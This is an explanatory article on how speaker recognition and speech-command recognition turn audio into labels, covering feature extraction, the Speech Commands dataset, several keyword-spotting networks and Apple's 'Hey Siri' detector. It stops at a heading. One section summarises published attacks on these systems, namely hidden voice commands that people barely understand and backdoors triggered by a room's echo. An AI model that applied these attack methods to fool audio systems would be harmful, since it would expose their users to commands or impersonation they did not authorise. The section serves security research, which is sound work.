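# Speaker recognition and speech command recognition: how the systems work and why attacks are tested on them

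## How an audio recognition system turns sound into a label

Speaker recognition identifies who is talking from the sound of their voice. Banks can use it to confirm a caller's identity. Speech command recognition, also called keyword spotting, identifies which of a few known words somebody said. A phone uses it to wake when someone says "Hey Google." In both cases, software takes in a recording and returns one answer from a short list.

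Both forms of speaker recognition, verification and identification, begin with enrollment, in which each person records some speech and the software stores a reference computed from it. In speaker verification, the software compares the caller's voice only with the reference of the person the caller claims to be. In speaker identification, the caller makes no claim, and the software looks for the best match among several people's references.

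Full speech-to-text, by contrast, turns speech of any length into written sentences, and it tends to run on a server rather than on the phone. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018), which introduced a public collection of recorded words, explains that sending a server everything a phone's microphone picks up would cost too much and pose too great a privacy risk. A small model therefore runs on the phone all day, and the phone sends audio to a larger model on a server only after the small model detects the trigger phrase. The small model has to use little power, and most of its input is silence, background noise or conversation not directed at the phone.

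Security researchers often test attacks on speaker recognition and speech command recognition together. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, a study of an attack that plays a short sound over live speech, called the pair "two representative types of intelligent audio systems". They describe any such system with one function. A recording is a list x of n numbers between −1 and 1, each giving the level of the microphone signal at one instant. The system is a function f that turns the list into m probabilities, one for each possible answer:

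f(x) = [p₀, p₁, …, pₘ₋₁], where every p lies between 0 and 1 and all of them add up to 1.

The label is the answer with the largest probability. If the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "up", and the output is [0.07, 0.81, 0.12], the label is "no". The same formula describes a speaker recogniser if the three words are replaced with the names of three employees. An attacker who can find a waveform that moves the largest probability to a different position therefore has, in principle, a method for attacking both kinds of system. The formula leaves out a lot, including what happens when none of the listed answers is right and how the system handles continuous sound.

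### Two diagrams of the pipeline

Between the waveform and the probabilities lie several stages. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, drew a typical speech recogniser as four boxes: pre-processing, feature extraction, model-based prediction and post-processing. Their recogniser produces text, but a command or speaker recogniser has much the same layout with a label at the end. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, drew three boxes for speech command and speaker recognition: data augmentation, feature extraction and model training, with deployment to follow. (Their paper presents TrojanRoom, a backdoor that a room's echo triggers.)

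The diagrams differ because Carlini and colleagues show a finished system in use, while Chen and colleagues show how a developer builds one. Feature extraction appears in both and must work the same way in both. A settings file for wake-word detection in ESPHome, open-source software for home devices, includes a comment that the values must match those the developer used in training. The rest of each diagram shows where an attacker could intervene. Anyone within earshot of a finished system can supply it with sound, but tampering with the training recordings requires access before the model exists.

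### Pre-processing

An audio recognition system first samples the sound by measuring the microphone signal thousands of times a second. Li and colleagues describe 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements a second, as a common rate in intelligent audio systems. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz recording loses everything above 8 kHz, although humans can hear up to about 20 kHz. Some keyword spotters sample at 8 kHz, which lowers the limit to 4 kHz.

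The system then cleans the audio. Carlini and colleagues describe this step as filtering out frequencies beyond the range of the human voice and dropping stretches where the energy falls below a threshold. They stress that this is crude, because a sound that is not speech still gets through if it is loud enough and in the right range. The cut-offs vary between systems, and the keyword spotters in *An Experimental Analysis of the Power Consumption of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) keep only the band from 20 Hz to 4 kHz. Some models also need clips of a fixed length, so the audio tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, pads clips shorter than one second with zeros.

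Augmentation happens only during training. The developer alters the training clips to cover more varied conditions than the original recordings do. By default, TensorFlow's (2017) example code for keyword spotting shifts clips randomly in time, within a range of 100 milliseconds, and mixes background noise into 80% of them. Chen and colleagues also list simulated room echo among the usual methods. The altered clips keep their original labels, so the model is trained to give the same answer whether a word is spoken in a quiet room or over a running tap. In that sense augmentation also discards information, since the model learns to ignore differences that any listener would notice.

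### From waveform to features

Most systems first convert the waveform into a compact description of its frequencies. The standard descriptions are log-mel features and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). A neural network can also take the raw samples as input, but this is usually avoided because it requires too much computation, according to *A Fast Network Exploration Strategy to Profile Low Energy Consumption* (2022). *Efficient Keyword Spotting by capturing long-range interactions with Temporal Lambda Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments with raw input, which had not improved keyword spotting results by then.

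**Framing.** The software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces called frames, usually 20 to 30 milliseconds long, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. Speech changes little within so short a time. Each frame is then multiplied by a curve that fades its edges, because an abrupt cut would create frequencies that were never in the sound. The keyword spotter in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) uses the Hamming window:

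w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46 · cos(2πn / N)

Here n is the position in the frame and N is the frame's length. The value is 0.08 at the edges and 1 in the middle. Frames overlap, so a sound at the faded edge of one frame is nearer the middle of a neighbouring one.

**Short-time Fourier transform.** A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Applied to a whole clip, it shows which frequencies occurred and loses when they occurred, so "no" and a reversed "no" would have the same frequency strengths. Applied to each frame in turn, it keeps a rough record of time. The result for each frequency k is a complex number X[k], and the next step keeps only its squared size:

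P[k] = |X[k]|² / N

Squaring discards the phase, which is the point each frequency has reached in its cycle at the start of the frame. Some of that information is preserved indirectly because neighbouring frames overlap and constrain one another.

**Mel filters.** People distinguish low pitches more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. One common formula is m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. On this scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz spans about 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 Hz spans fewer than 140. The software spaces overlapping triangular filters evenly along the scale and adds up the energy under each. The 2025 microcontroller system has 40 filters between 40 Hz and 7.6 kHz. By the formula above, the lowest would be about 90 Hz wide and the highest about 900 Hz. Many different arrangements of energy inside that top band add up to the same value, so later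 stages of the pipeline cannot distinguish them.

**Logarithm.** Taking the logarithm of each sum compresses the range between loud and soft without discarding information. Doubling a recording's amplitude quadruples its energy, which adds the same constant to every filter value after the logarithm. The pipeline in *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) also subtracts the mean from the features, which removes this constant when the features are log-mel. A clip and a louder copy of it then give the model the same input.

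**Discrete cosine transform.** Taking the logarithm gives log-mel features, and applying a discrete cosine transform to them gives MFCCs. Neighbouring filters overlap, so their values tend to rise and fall together. The transform rewrites the row of values as a sum of wave patterns, from very smooth to very rapid, and returns the strength of each pattern as a coefficient. The early coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends mostly on the position of the mouth and tongue. The later ones describe fine ripple, much of which comes from the pitch of the voice, so keeping only the early coefficients removes that ripple.

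How many to keep is a matter of choice. Sphinx, the open-source recogniser that Carlini and colleagues examined, keeps 13 coefficients out of 40, and the 2025 microcontroller system keeps 20. Carlini and colleagues compress the whole recipe into one line:

MFCC(x) = C · log(B · |Ax|²)

In this line, x is a single frame of 410 samples. A combines an initial filter that weakens low frequencies, the fading, and the Fourier transform, and it outputs 257 values. B is the mel filtering, which reduces these to 40, and C is the cosine transform, which reduces them to 13.

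Neural networks can handle inputs that rise and fall together, so many keyword spotters skip the last step. The systems in *End-to-End Streaming Keyword Spotting* (2018), for instance, use 40 log-mel values per frame. ESPHome's *preprocessor_settings.h*, in a development version from October 2026, still specifies 40 features for each 30-millisecond slice of sound, covering 125 to 7,500 Hz.

### One second of sound in numbers

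The defaults in TensorFlow's example code make a convenient case: a clip of one second at 16 kHz, a window of 30 milliseconds (480 samples) and a step of 10 milliseconds (160 samples). The code that TensorFlow (2017) supplies for the models computes the number of frames as

1 + (16,000 − 480) / 160 = 98.

The last frame ends exactly on the last sample. A Fourier routine typically pads 480 samples to 512, the next power of two, and returns 257 distinct frequency values per frame. With 40 mel filters, the sizes develop like this:

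| Stage | Shape | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 samples | 16,000 |
| Overlapping frames | 98 × 480 | 47,040 |
| Power spectrum | 98 × 257 | 25,186 |
| Log-mel features | 98 × 40 | 3,920 |
| MFCCs, all 40 kept | 98 × 40 | 3,920 |
| MFCCs, 13 kept | 98 × 13 | 1,274 |

Overlap between frames at first nearly triples the amount of data. The mel filters then reduce it to about a quarter of the original 16,000 numbers. If the system keeps all 40 coefficients, the cosine transform loses nothing, because it can be reversed. A count of numbers is only a rough measure of information, but it shows which step reduces the data most.

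Other designers compress the audio much more. *A Fast Network Exploration Strategy* reduces 22,050 samples to a grid of 44 by 13, or 572 numbers. In *Low-Power Audio Keyword Spotting using Tsetlin Machines* (2021), which uses a small classifier built from logical rules, accuracy stayed at around 90.5% as the step between frames grew from 30 to 100 milliseconds, and dropped slightly after that. Telling a handful of words apart evidently takes little detail. Designers can therefore discard the rest, and an attacker can change the discarded part without affecting the label.

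### Why different sounds can give the same features

A smooth function that turns 16,000 numbers into 3,920 must give many different waveforms the same result. In the simplest case, multiplying every sample of a recording by −1 leaves its features exactly the same, which is harmless because people normally cannot hear the difference either. It becomes a problem when the features leave out something that human hearing relies on, because two recordings can then sound quite different to a person but give the model nearly the same grid of numbers.

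Carlini and colleagues converted spoken commands into MFCCs and back into sound, aiming to keep what a recogniser uses and lose much of what a human listener needs. They played the results through loudspeakers to two smartphones running Google's speech recognition, with background noise in the room, and paid people online to write down what they heard. The phones recognised the distorted version of "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials (95%), while only 22% of the human transcriptions were right. The method worked less well for "Turn on airplane mode", which the phones recognised in 45% of trials and people transcribed correctly 24% of the time. It failed for "Call 911", where people understood 94% of the distorted versions and the phones recognised 40%.

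Across all three commands, the phones' recognition rate fell from 85% for normal speech to 60% for distorted speech, so distortion makes an attack less reliable. The gap between human and machine recognition is real, but it depends heavily on the phrase. The human figures probably overstate how well a phone's owner would understand a distorted command, because the listeners could replay each recording and earned extra for a correct answer, whereas an owner might hear the noise only once. The phones ran the 2016 recogniser, so the percentages are out of date.

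### Prediction and post-processing

The model turns the features into scores. Hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of sound units with a probability for each transition, were still common when Carlini and colleagues wrote. Neural networks have since become standard, and a convolutional network can process the 98-by-40 grid much like a small picture. Training adjusts the network's parameters, usually written θ, until its answers fit a set of labelled recordings. Chen and colleagues write the goal as finding the θ that minimises the average of L(f_θ(x), y), where y is the correct label for recording x and the loss L grows as the answer gets worse. This goal doesn't require the network to use the cues that people use, so it can use any cues that separate the labels in the training data.

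In many speaker recognisers, the network computes a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the voice. An additional stage then compares this embedding with the one from enrolment and produces a score. The system can therefore enrol new people without retraining the network.

Post-processing turns scores into a decision. A transcription system ranks candidate sentences using grammar and how often words occur together. A keyword spotter receives a continuous stream of audio without markers for where words begin. Warden points out that it needs at least a crude rule against reporting the same word several times in quick succession. The baseline system in *End-to-End Streaming Keyword Spotting* averages the model's probabilities over the previous 100 frames before it computes a final score. An attack sound that disturbs the output for only a few frames may have little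 effect on this average. An attack that succeeds on isolated clips can therefore do worse on the same model inside a product.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The formula of Li and colleagues always selects a label from its list. If the list holds ten employees and a stranger speaks, one of the ten still gets the largest probability. This is a closed-set decision, and it is safe only when the true answer is certain to be on the list. An open-set decision allows for "none of these". Chen and colleagues treat both speech command recognition and speaker recognition as open-set tasks in general, with a class called "unknown" for everything outside the list. A speaker verifier gets the same effect by accepting a voice only if its score passes a threshold.

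With a threshold come two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance the system lets in somebody it should have kept out, or wakes up when nobody said the phrase. In a false rejection it turns away the right person or misses the phrase. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Take a verifier that has scored ten attempts by the true speaker and ten by other people:

- True speaker: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.42
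- Other people: 0.69, 0.61, 0.52, 0.45, 0.40, 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15, 0.09

| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.60, both error rates are 20%, so the system's equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system in one number without requiring them to choose a threshold. Operators have to choose one, and they seldom choose the point where the two rates are equal. A bank would probably prefer 0.70, which lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine customers.

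A small error rate can still produce many errors when the system makes many decisions. If a keyword spotter makes a decision every second and one in a thousand is a false alarm, it will produce about 86 false alarms a day. If a speaker identifier compares a stranger with 100 enrolled people, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the stranger will match at least one of them about 63% of the time.

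The EER has a more basic weakness as a measure of security, because the "other people" in a standard test are ordinary speakers who are not trying to imitate anyone or confuse the software. A low EER shows that accidental confusions are rare, but not how often a sound designed to fool the system would succeed. Measuring that requires different experiments, which have their own terminology.

### The vocabulary of attacks

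An **adversarial perturbation** is a change δ to a recording x, computed so that the model gives a wrong answer for x + δ. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "yes" when somebody says "no", while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer is enough. Attackers usually try to keep δ quiet or inconspicuous, and researchers often report its loudness relative to the speech in decibels. The hidden commands of Carlini and colleagues are somewhat different, since they only have to be hard for people to understand and need not resemble a harmless recording.

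Adversarial perturbations exploit the model, whose output can change sharply in response to a difference in the features that a listener would hardly notice in the sound. The loss of detail in feature extraction cannot by itself explain these perturbations. Identical features always give identical model outputs, so a perturbation must change the features to change the label.

A **backdoor** is a hidden rule inside the model. Usually, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular tone, to a small part of the training recordings and gives those recordings a chosen label. After training, the model behaves normally on ordinary speech but gives the chosen label when the trigger is present, so normal accuracy on clean test recordings isn't evidence that the model lacks a backdoor.

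**White-box** and **black-box** describe what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each small change to the sound affects the output. Li and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. A black-box attacker can only submit sounds and see the outputs. Neither term specifies whether the attacker has access to the training data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows no internal details of the system but can alter the recordings it learns from, which in many settings would be harder than learning those details.

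The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. It is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. With only 40 trials, the 38 successes for "OK Google" are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%. A success here means only that the phone recognised the command, but a hidden command fully succeeds only if the owner also fails to understand it. For untargeted attacks, the rate must be compared with the model's ordinary error rate, because a model that gets 10% of clean clips wrong would get some of the attacked clips wrong anyway.

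In an **over-the-air test**, researchers play the sound through a loudspeaker and record it with a microphone. In what Chen and colleagues call an over-the-line test, they feed the file straight into the software. Over-the-air attacks are harder because loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies, other noises mix in, and the signal fades with distance. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the phones stopped detecting speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 decibels louder than the background.

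The room itself also changes the sound, and the **room impulse response** describes how. It is the record of what a microphone would pick up after a single, extremely short click: first the click itself, then its reflections from walls, floor and furniture. Imagine a room with only one reflection, which arrives 10 milliseconds late and at half strength. At 16 kHz the delay is 160 samples, so the microphone receives

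x(t) + 0.5 · x(t − 160).

A real room adds many such terms, so the recording has the general form h ∗ x + w, where h is the impulse response, w is background noise, and ∗ is convolution, which adds up all the delayed and weakened copies of x. This is a good approximation as long as nothing in the room moves. The impulse response h changes with the furniture and the positions of the source and microphone.

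Developers augment training data with room impulse responses to prepare a model for echo. An attacker can use the same recordings to simulate many rooms in advance and look for a perturbation that works in most of them, as Li and colleagues did with 218 measured responses. Chen and colleagues used the impulse response of one particular room as the trigger of a backdoor, so the attacker only has to speak in that room to activate it.

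## Google's speech command classifier and its dataset

Researchers usually train command recognisers on Speech Commands, a public collection of recorded words that Pete Warden assembled at Google. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026), a study of keyword spotting on programmable chips, calls it the most popular dataset for the task. Google distributed a small neural network with the recordings, and anyone could download both and train a working classifier on an ordinary computer in a few hours. An introductory TensorFlow tutorial still uses part of the data and compares the exercise to MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which many students train their first image classifier.

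### How Warden collected the clips

Warden wanted recordings like the ones a phone has to process, so he didn't use studios. Volunteers opened a web page and recorded themselves on their own phones and laptops. He asked them to sit alone with the door closed, to keep other people's conversations out of the data. The page showed one word at a time for 1.5 seconds while it recorded. It shuffled the words, because people may pronounce a word differently when they say it several times in a row.

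A full session took about six minutes and produced 135 recordings, five of each core word and one of each auxiliary word. The core words include the digits and commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop". The ten auxiliary words, among them "bird", "Marvin" and "tree", are examples for a model to learn to ignore. Warden chose "tree" because it sounds like one of the core words. The finished dataset has only about 40 clips per speaker, so a large share of the possible recordings were either never received or failed the checks.

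Those checks began with a script that deleted compressed files smaller than 5 KB, which contained hardly any sound. A second tool removed clips that were too quiet and kept only the loudest second of each remaining recording, which tended to put the word in the middle. One paid worker then listened to each clip and typed the word they heard, and Warden dropped the clip if the answer did not match the label. The labels should therefore be fairly reliable, but the clips are easier to recognize than everyday speech, because mumbled words that workers misheard never reached the test set.

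| | Version 1 (2017) | Version 2 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 30 | 35 |
| Clips | 64,727 | 105,829 |
| Speakers | 1,881 | 2,618 |
| Accuracy of Google's network, trained and tested on this version | 85.4% | 88.2% |

The five new words are "backward", "forward", "follow", "learn" and "visual". Warden also trained the network on version 2 and tested it on version 1, where it scored 89.7%. It made almost 30% fewer errors on that test than the same network trained on version 1.

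That comparison would be invalid if version 2's training data included test clips from version 1. TensorFlow (2017) prevents this with a hash, a calculation that always turns the same file name into the same random-looking number. Based on that number, the code assigns about 80% of the files to training, 10% to validation (checks during development) and 10% to testing. It ignores the part of the name that distinguishes one person's recordings from each other, so all clips from a speaker go into the same set and stay there when Google adds more. The test therefore measures how well a model handles unfamiliar voices. The separation is probably imperfect, because Warden collected no names and a volunteer who returned on a second device would count as a new speaker.

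### Ten, twelve or thirty-five classes

Papers report accuracy "on Speech Commands" for at least three different tasks. One has 35 classes, one for each word in the dataset. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) uses this version, with 84,843 clips for training, 9,981 for development and 11,005 for testing.

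Warden's standard test has 12 classes. Ten are the commands "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". The dataset's other 25 words are all labeled "unknown", and clips without speech are labeled "silence". The classes are about equal in size, so TensorFlow's version, with 4,890 test clips, has a little over 400 per class. The 10-class version of the test keeps only the commands.

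A model's score on one version of the task is a poor guide to its score on the others. "Three" and "tree" are easy to confuse, and a 35-class model makes an error whenever it mistakes one for the other, while a 12-class model can correctly label both "unknown". However, the 12-class model must reject words that resemble its commands. A 10-class model never has to, because every clip it receives contains one of its ten words.

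The "unknown" class is also limited to 25 words, and TensorFlow's code draws from the same 25 for training and testing, with different speakers. A model can do well on the test by learning what those words, such as "house" and "bird", sound like. The test doesn't measure how the model would respond to a word outside the 25, such as "window".

The "silence" class is also defined in two ways. Warden's downloadable test set fills it with one-second cuts from the dataset's background noise, which includes a running tap, dishwashing and a cat. *CircleMatch* (Sun and Gao, 2026), a study of very small keyword spotters, instead uses clips that contain only zeros. Any reasonable model should recognise those, which makes a twelfth of the score very easy to get.

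### One "yes" through Google's network

The default network in TensorFlow's code roughly follows a design from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Small-footprint Keyword Spotting* (Sainath and Parada, 2015). If somebody says "yes", the software converts the one-second clip into MFCCs and gives the network a grid of 98 time steps by 40 coefficients.

The first layer slides 64 filters over this grid. Each filter is a grid of weights 20 time steps long, which covers about 220 milliseconds of sound, and 8 coefficients wide. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is high where the sound resembles the filter's pattern. One filter might come to respond to the hiss at the end of "yes" and another to the glide at its start, although nobody assigns these roles. The layer pads the edges with zeros,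 so each filter produces a new grid of 98 by 40.

The network then sets all negative values to zero and keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block. This second step, called max pooling, shrinks the grids to 49 by 20 and makes the exact position of a sound matter less.

A second layer applies another 64 filters, each of which looks at all 64 grids at once. Because of the pooling, one of these filters covers about 410 milliseconds of the original sound, long enough to pick up a vowel followed by a hiss. Its output has 49 × 20 × 64 = 62,720 numbers. The final layer gives each of these numbers a separate weight for each of the 12 labels and adds up the products, which yields 12 scores, z₀ to z₁₁. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

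pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₁)]

Suppose the scores are 6 for "yes", 3 for "unknown", 2 for "left" and 0 for the other nine labels. "Yes" then gets a probability of about 92%, "unknown" 4.6% and "left" 1.7%, so the software returns "yes". The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same amount to all 12 scores doesn't change them.

The sizes in the code give the following counts of parameters (weights and biases) and multiplications per clip:

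| Layer | Output | Parameters | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 98 × 40 × 64 | 20 × 8 × 64 + 64 = 10,304 | 40.1 million |
| Max pooling | 49 × 20 × 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Second convolution | 49 × 20 × 64 | 10 × 4 × 64 × 64 + 64 = 163,904 | 160.6 million |
| Final layer | 12 | 62,720 × 12 + 12 = 752,652 | 0.8 million |
| Total | | 926,860 | 201.5 million |

The final layer holds 81% of the parameters but does less than 1% of the multiplications. It is large because it has separate weights for every position in the grid, so it has to learn that a hiss counts towards "yes" at 600 milliseconds and learn it again at 620. The convolutions reuse a few weights at thousands of positions, which saves memory but takes a lot of arithmetic. A designer therefore has to shrink the final layer to make the model smaller, and reduce the arithmetic in the convolutions to save battery power.

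The same file contains a network for slower devices. Its filters span the whole clip and slide only across the coefficients. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 5.6 million multiplications. According to the code's comments, it also has fewer parameters, but with the default settings it has slightly more, 949,862.

Training starts from random weights. TensorFlow's script takes 100 clips at a time, computes the loss for each, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. For the "yes" above, the loss is about 0.09; it would be 2.3 if the network had given "yes" only 10%. The script repeats this 18,000 times and makes the adjustments ten times smaller for the last 3,000 rounds. It uses each clip about 50 times, usually with a different time shift and different noise. Training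 also uses dropout, which sets a random half of the values to zero after each convolution, making the network less likely to rely on any single filter.

### BC-ResNet

In 2018 Warden described the response of the 88.2% model as reasonable but far from perfect, and expected better designs to overtake it. Kim, Chang and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm presented one such design, BC-ResNet, in *Broadcasted Residual Learning for Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2021). BC-ResNet-1, the smallest of several sizes, has 9,200 parameters, about a hundredth as many as the TensorFlow network, and scores 96.9% on the 12-class test for version 2 of the dataset.

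Earlier compact networks used one of two kinds of convolution. A one-dimensional convolution slides only along time, which is cheap, but a pattern that moves to a slightly higher frequency looks like a new pattern. A two-dimensional convolution slides along frequency as well and can recognise the shifted pattern, at a higher cost. (The TensorFlow network slides in both directions too, but its second axis consists of MFCCs, where neighbouring numbers do not stand for neighbouring frequencies. BC-ResNet takes log-mel features, where they do.)

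Kim and colleagues combine the two in each block of their network:

y = x + f₂(x) + BC(f₁(avg(f₂(x))))

Here x is the grid that enters the block and y is the grid that leaves it. First, f₂ applies a light filter across three neighbouring frequency bands. The block then averages over all frequencies, leaving a single row of values over time for each channel (a channel is one of the grids that a layer's filters produce). f₁ then filters this row along time and mixes the channels. BC stands for broadcasting, which copies the row back to every frequency so that the block can add it to the grid. The sum also includes x and f₂(x) directly, which preserves the frequency detail that averaging would lose.

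Mixing channels takes most of the computation in a tiny network. A two-dimensional network would mix them on every row of the grid, but BC-ResNet does so on only one row, which divides the computation for this step by the number of rows. BC-ResNet-1 needs 3.1 million multiplications per clip in total, about 1/65 as many as the TensorFlow network.

Most of the reduction in parameters comes from the end of the network. After 12 blocks, BC-ResNet-1 collapses the frequency axis and averages over time, which leaves 32 numbers for the entire clip. Turning these into 12 scores takes 384 weights, compared with 752,640 in the TensorFlow network. The averaging also makes a hiss count the same wherever it occurs in the clip.

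Broadcasting probably accounts for a modest part of the gain from 88.2% to 96.9%. Kim and colleagues also trained for longer, with a different schedule and newer components throughout. In their comparison under matched training, a purely two-dimensional network with 7,900 parameters reached 94.9%, and a purely one-dimensional one with 27,300 reached 95.7%. Both were already well ahead of the TensorFlow network, and broadcasting added one or two percentage points over them.

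The larger versions have the same layout with more channels. BC-ResNet-8 has 321,000 parameters, about a third as many as the TensorFlow network. It scores 98.7%, or about 64 mistakes in 4,890 clips, while BC-ResNet-1 makes about 150.

### Compact models in 2026

Recent work has made the models even smaller. Sun and Gao describe four versions of CircleMatch, which have from 982 to 6,694 parameters. *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* (Godavarti, 2026) tests somewhat larger models that update their answer with each new frame of sound. All the scores below are for 12 classes on version 2 of the dataset.

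| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CircleMatch D4 | 982 | 86.9% |
| CircleMatch D8 | 1,702 | 92.1% |
| CircleMatch D16 | 3,238 | 95.0% |
| CircleMatch D32 | 6,694 | 96.2% |
| BC-ResNet-1 (2021) | 9,200 | 96.9% |
| Godavarti, small | 24,812 | 96.8% |
| Godavarti, larger | 51,612 | 97.3% |
| BC-ResNet-8 (2021) | 321,000 | 98.7% |
| TensorFlow network (2018 result) | 926,860 | 88.2% |

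CircleMatch D8 beats the 2018 result with less than 1/500 of the parameters. It belongs to a family of models that compare clips with learned prototypes. Training produces five prototypes for each label, which are lists of numbers that represent typical moments in the word. The model compares every frame of a clip with every prototype, producing a curve for each prototype that peaks where the sound most resembles it. For "yes", the peaks should come in a particular order.

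To describe these curves without spending parameters, Sun and Gao place the frames around a circle, like minutes on a clock face. If w_t is the share of a curve that falls on frame t, and T is the number of frames, they compute

m = Σ w_t · exp(2πi · t / T)

The value m is the average position on the circle, written as a complex number. If the prototype matches at one moment, m lies close to the edge, and if the match is spread over the whole clip, m lies near the centre. The angle between the m of one prototype and the m of the next gives the delay between them. When the speaker starts a little later, all the points rotate together, so the distances and angles between them change little. Replacing the whole matching stage with a plain average over time and one linear layer cut the accuracy of D16 from 95.0% to 92.1%, so the timing information seems to help.

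The small differences in the table mean little. With 4,890 test clips, a score near 97% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way from chance alone. The tests also differ, since Sun and Gao use zeros for silence, while Kim and colleagues use the standard test set with its noise clips. If D32 gets every silent clip right, its error rate on the other 11 classes is about 4.1%, compared with 3.8% overall.

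Training also affects accuracy. Godavarti's figures come from single runs, and in a separate speed comparison, a model with the same 24,812 parameters, number of layers and time window scored 94.8%, two points below the figure in the table. Godavarti's baseline, a plain convolutional network with 25,628 parameters, reached 97.1%, slightly higher than the new design of similar size.

Much larger models have not been much more accurate than the small ones. *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference* (2026) reports 97.4% for a model with about 10 million parameters, but on the 10-class version, so the number does not belong in the table. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* puts the top accuracy on the dataset above 98%, which is hard to interpret without the number of classes. A 35-class score of 98% would not be directly comparable with BC-ResNet-8's 98.7%,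 because the model would have had to distinguish "three" from "tree".

### What one-second clips leave out

*Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* distinguishes word classification, which names the word in a given clip, from keyword spotting, which has to detect a word in continuous sound just after somebody says it. The scores above all measure word classification. To test keyword spotting, Warden also ran the network, which was 88% accurate on clips, on a ten-minute recording in which words occurred at random times amid noise. It identified 46% of the words correctly, mislabeled another 3% and missed the remaining 51%. It raised no false alarms. A less strict threshold might have caught more words but raised some false alarms.

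Warden's recording consisted of isolated words. Conversation is harder because it can include words that sound like commands. "Know" sounds exactly like "no", "write" sounds exactly like "right", and "cup" ends in "up", but the 25 words in the "unknown" class don't include "know", "write" or "cup". *Scalable Keyword Spotting via Modular Network Expansion* (2026) treats the dataset's own negative examples as biased for setting a false-alarm threshold, and instead uses speech from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read whole sentences aloud.

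The standard test is also far too short to measure rare false alarms. Only about 815 of its clips contain no command, or less than 14 minutes of sound. A model that classified all of them correctly could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have an actual false-alarm rate as high as one clip in 270. At one decision per second, that would be 13 false alarms an hour.

A classifier can handle uncut sound by running repeatedly on overlapping windows. *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device* (2026) does this every 128 milliseconds. Some window will then always be within 64 milliseconds of centring the word, which is inside the 100-millisecond shifts that TensorFlow's script uses in training. But the windows before and after it contain pieces of the word, and the model still has to label them. A window that starts halfway through "stop" might contain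 something that sounds like "up". Clip accuracy does not measure such mistakes or how long the user waits for a response, so Godavarti notes that a test on continuous sound normally needs separate figures for false acceptances, false rejections and delay.

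## Apple's "Hey Siri" detector: keyword spotting in a product

Apple's phones run a keyword spotter on a continuous stream of sound. The "Hey Siri" feature, introduced with the iPhone 6, starts the Siri assistant when somebody says those two words. At first it worked only while the phone was charging, but from the iPhone 6S onwards a low-power processor could run the detector all day. *Hey Siri* (Apple, 2017) describes the design, and *Personalized Hey Siri* (Apple, 2018) explains how the phone compares the speaker's voice with the owner's. The second article is old, but it gives error rates for the complete feature, which Apple's later description omits.

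### From frames to a score

Google's network produces one set of probabilities per clip, while Apple's detector produces a new score for every frame, about 100 times a second. Its neural network takes in about 20 frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, and outputs probabilities for about 20 classes of sound. Most of these classes are pieces of the phrase, such as the beginning, middle or end of the "s" in "Siri". The others are silence and all other speech. Since 0.2 seconds is too short to contain the whole phrase, a second step checks that the pieces came in the right order.

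That step keeps a running total for each piece of the phrase:

F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) ] + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for piece i at frame t, and F(i, t) is the best total for any path through the phrase that has reached piece i by then. Such a path either was already at piece i one frame earlier or has just moved on from piece i−1. The terms s and m are added to the total for staying and for moving on, and Apple bases them on how long each sound lasted in its training data. A fast speaker and a slow speaker can therefore both get a high score. The total for the last piece is the score for the whole phrase.

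Suppose a phrase has two pieces, A and B, and lasts four frames. In each frame, the network gives the correct piece a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.1, and staying in a piece or moving to the next adds nothing to the score. If somebody says A, A, B, B, the best path scores 4 × log 0.8, or about −0.9. If they say B, B, A, A, every path that starts in A and ends in B includes at least three frames with a probability of 0.1, so the best path scores about −7.1. Both recordings contain the same sounds for the same length of time, so a detector that averaged the network's output over the four frames would give them the same score.

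### A cascade of checks

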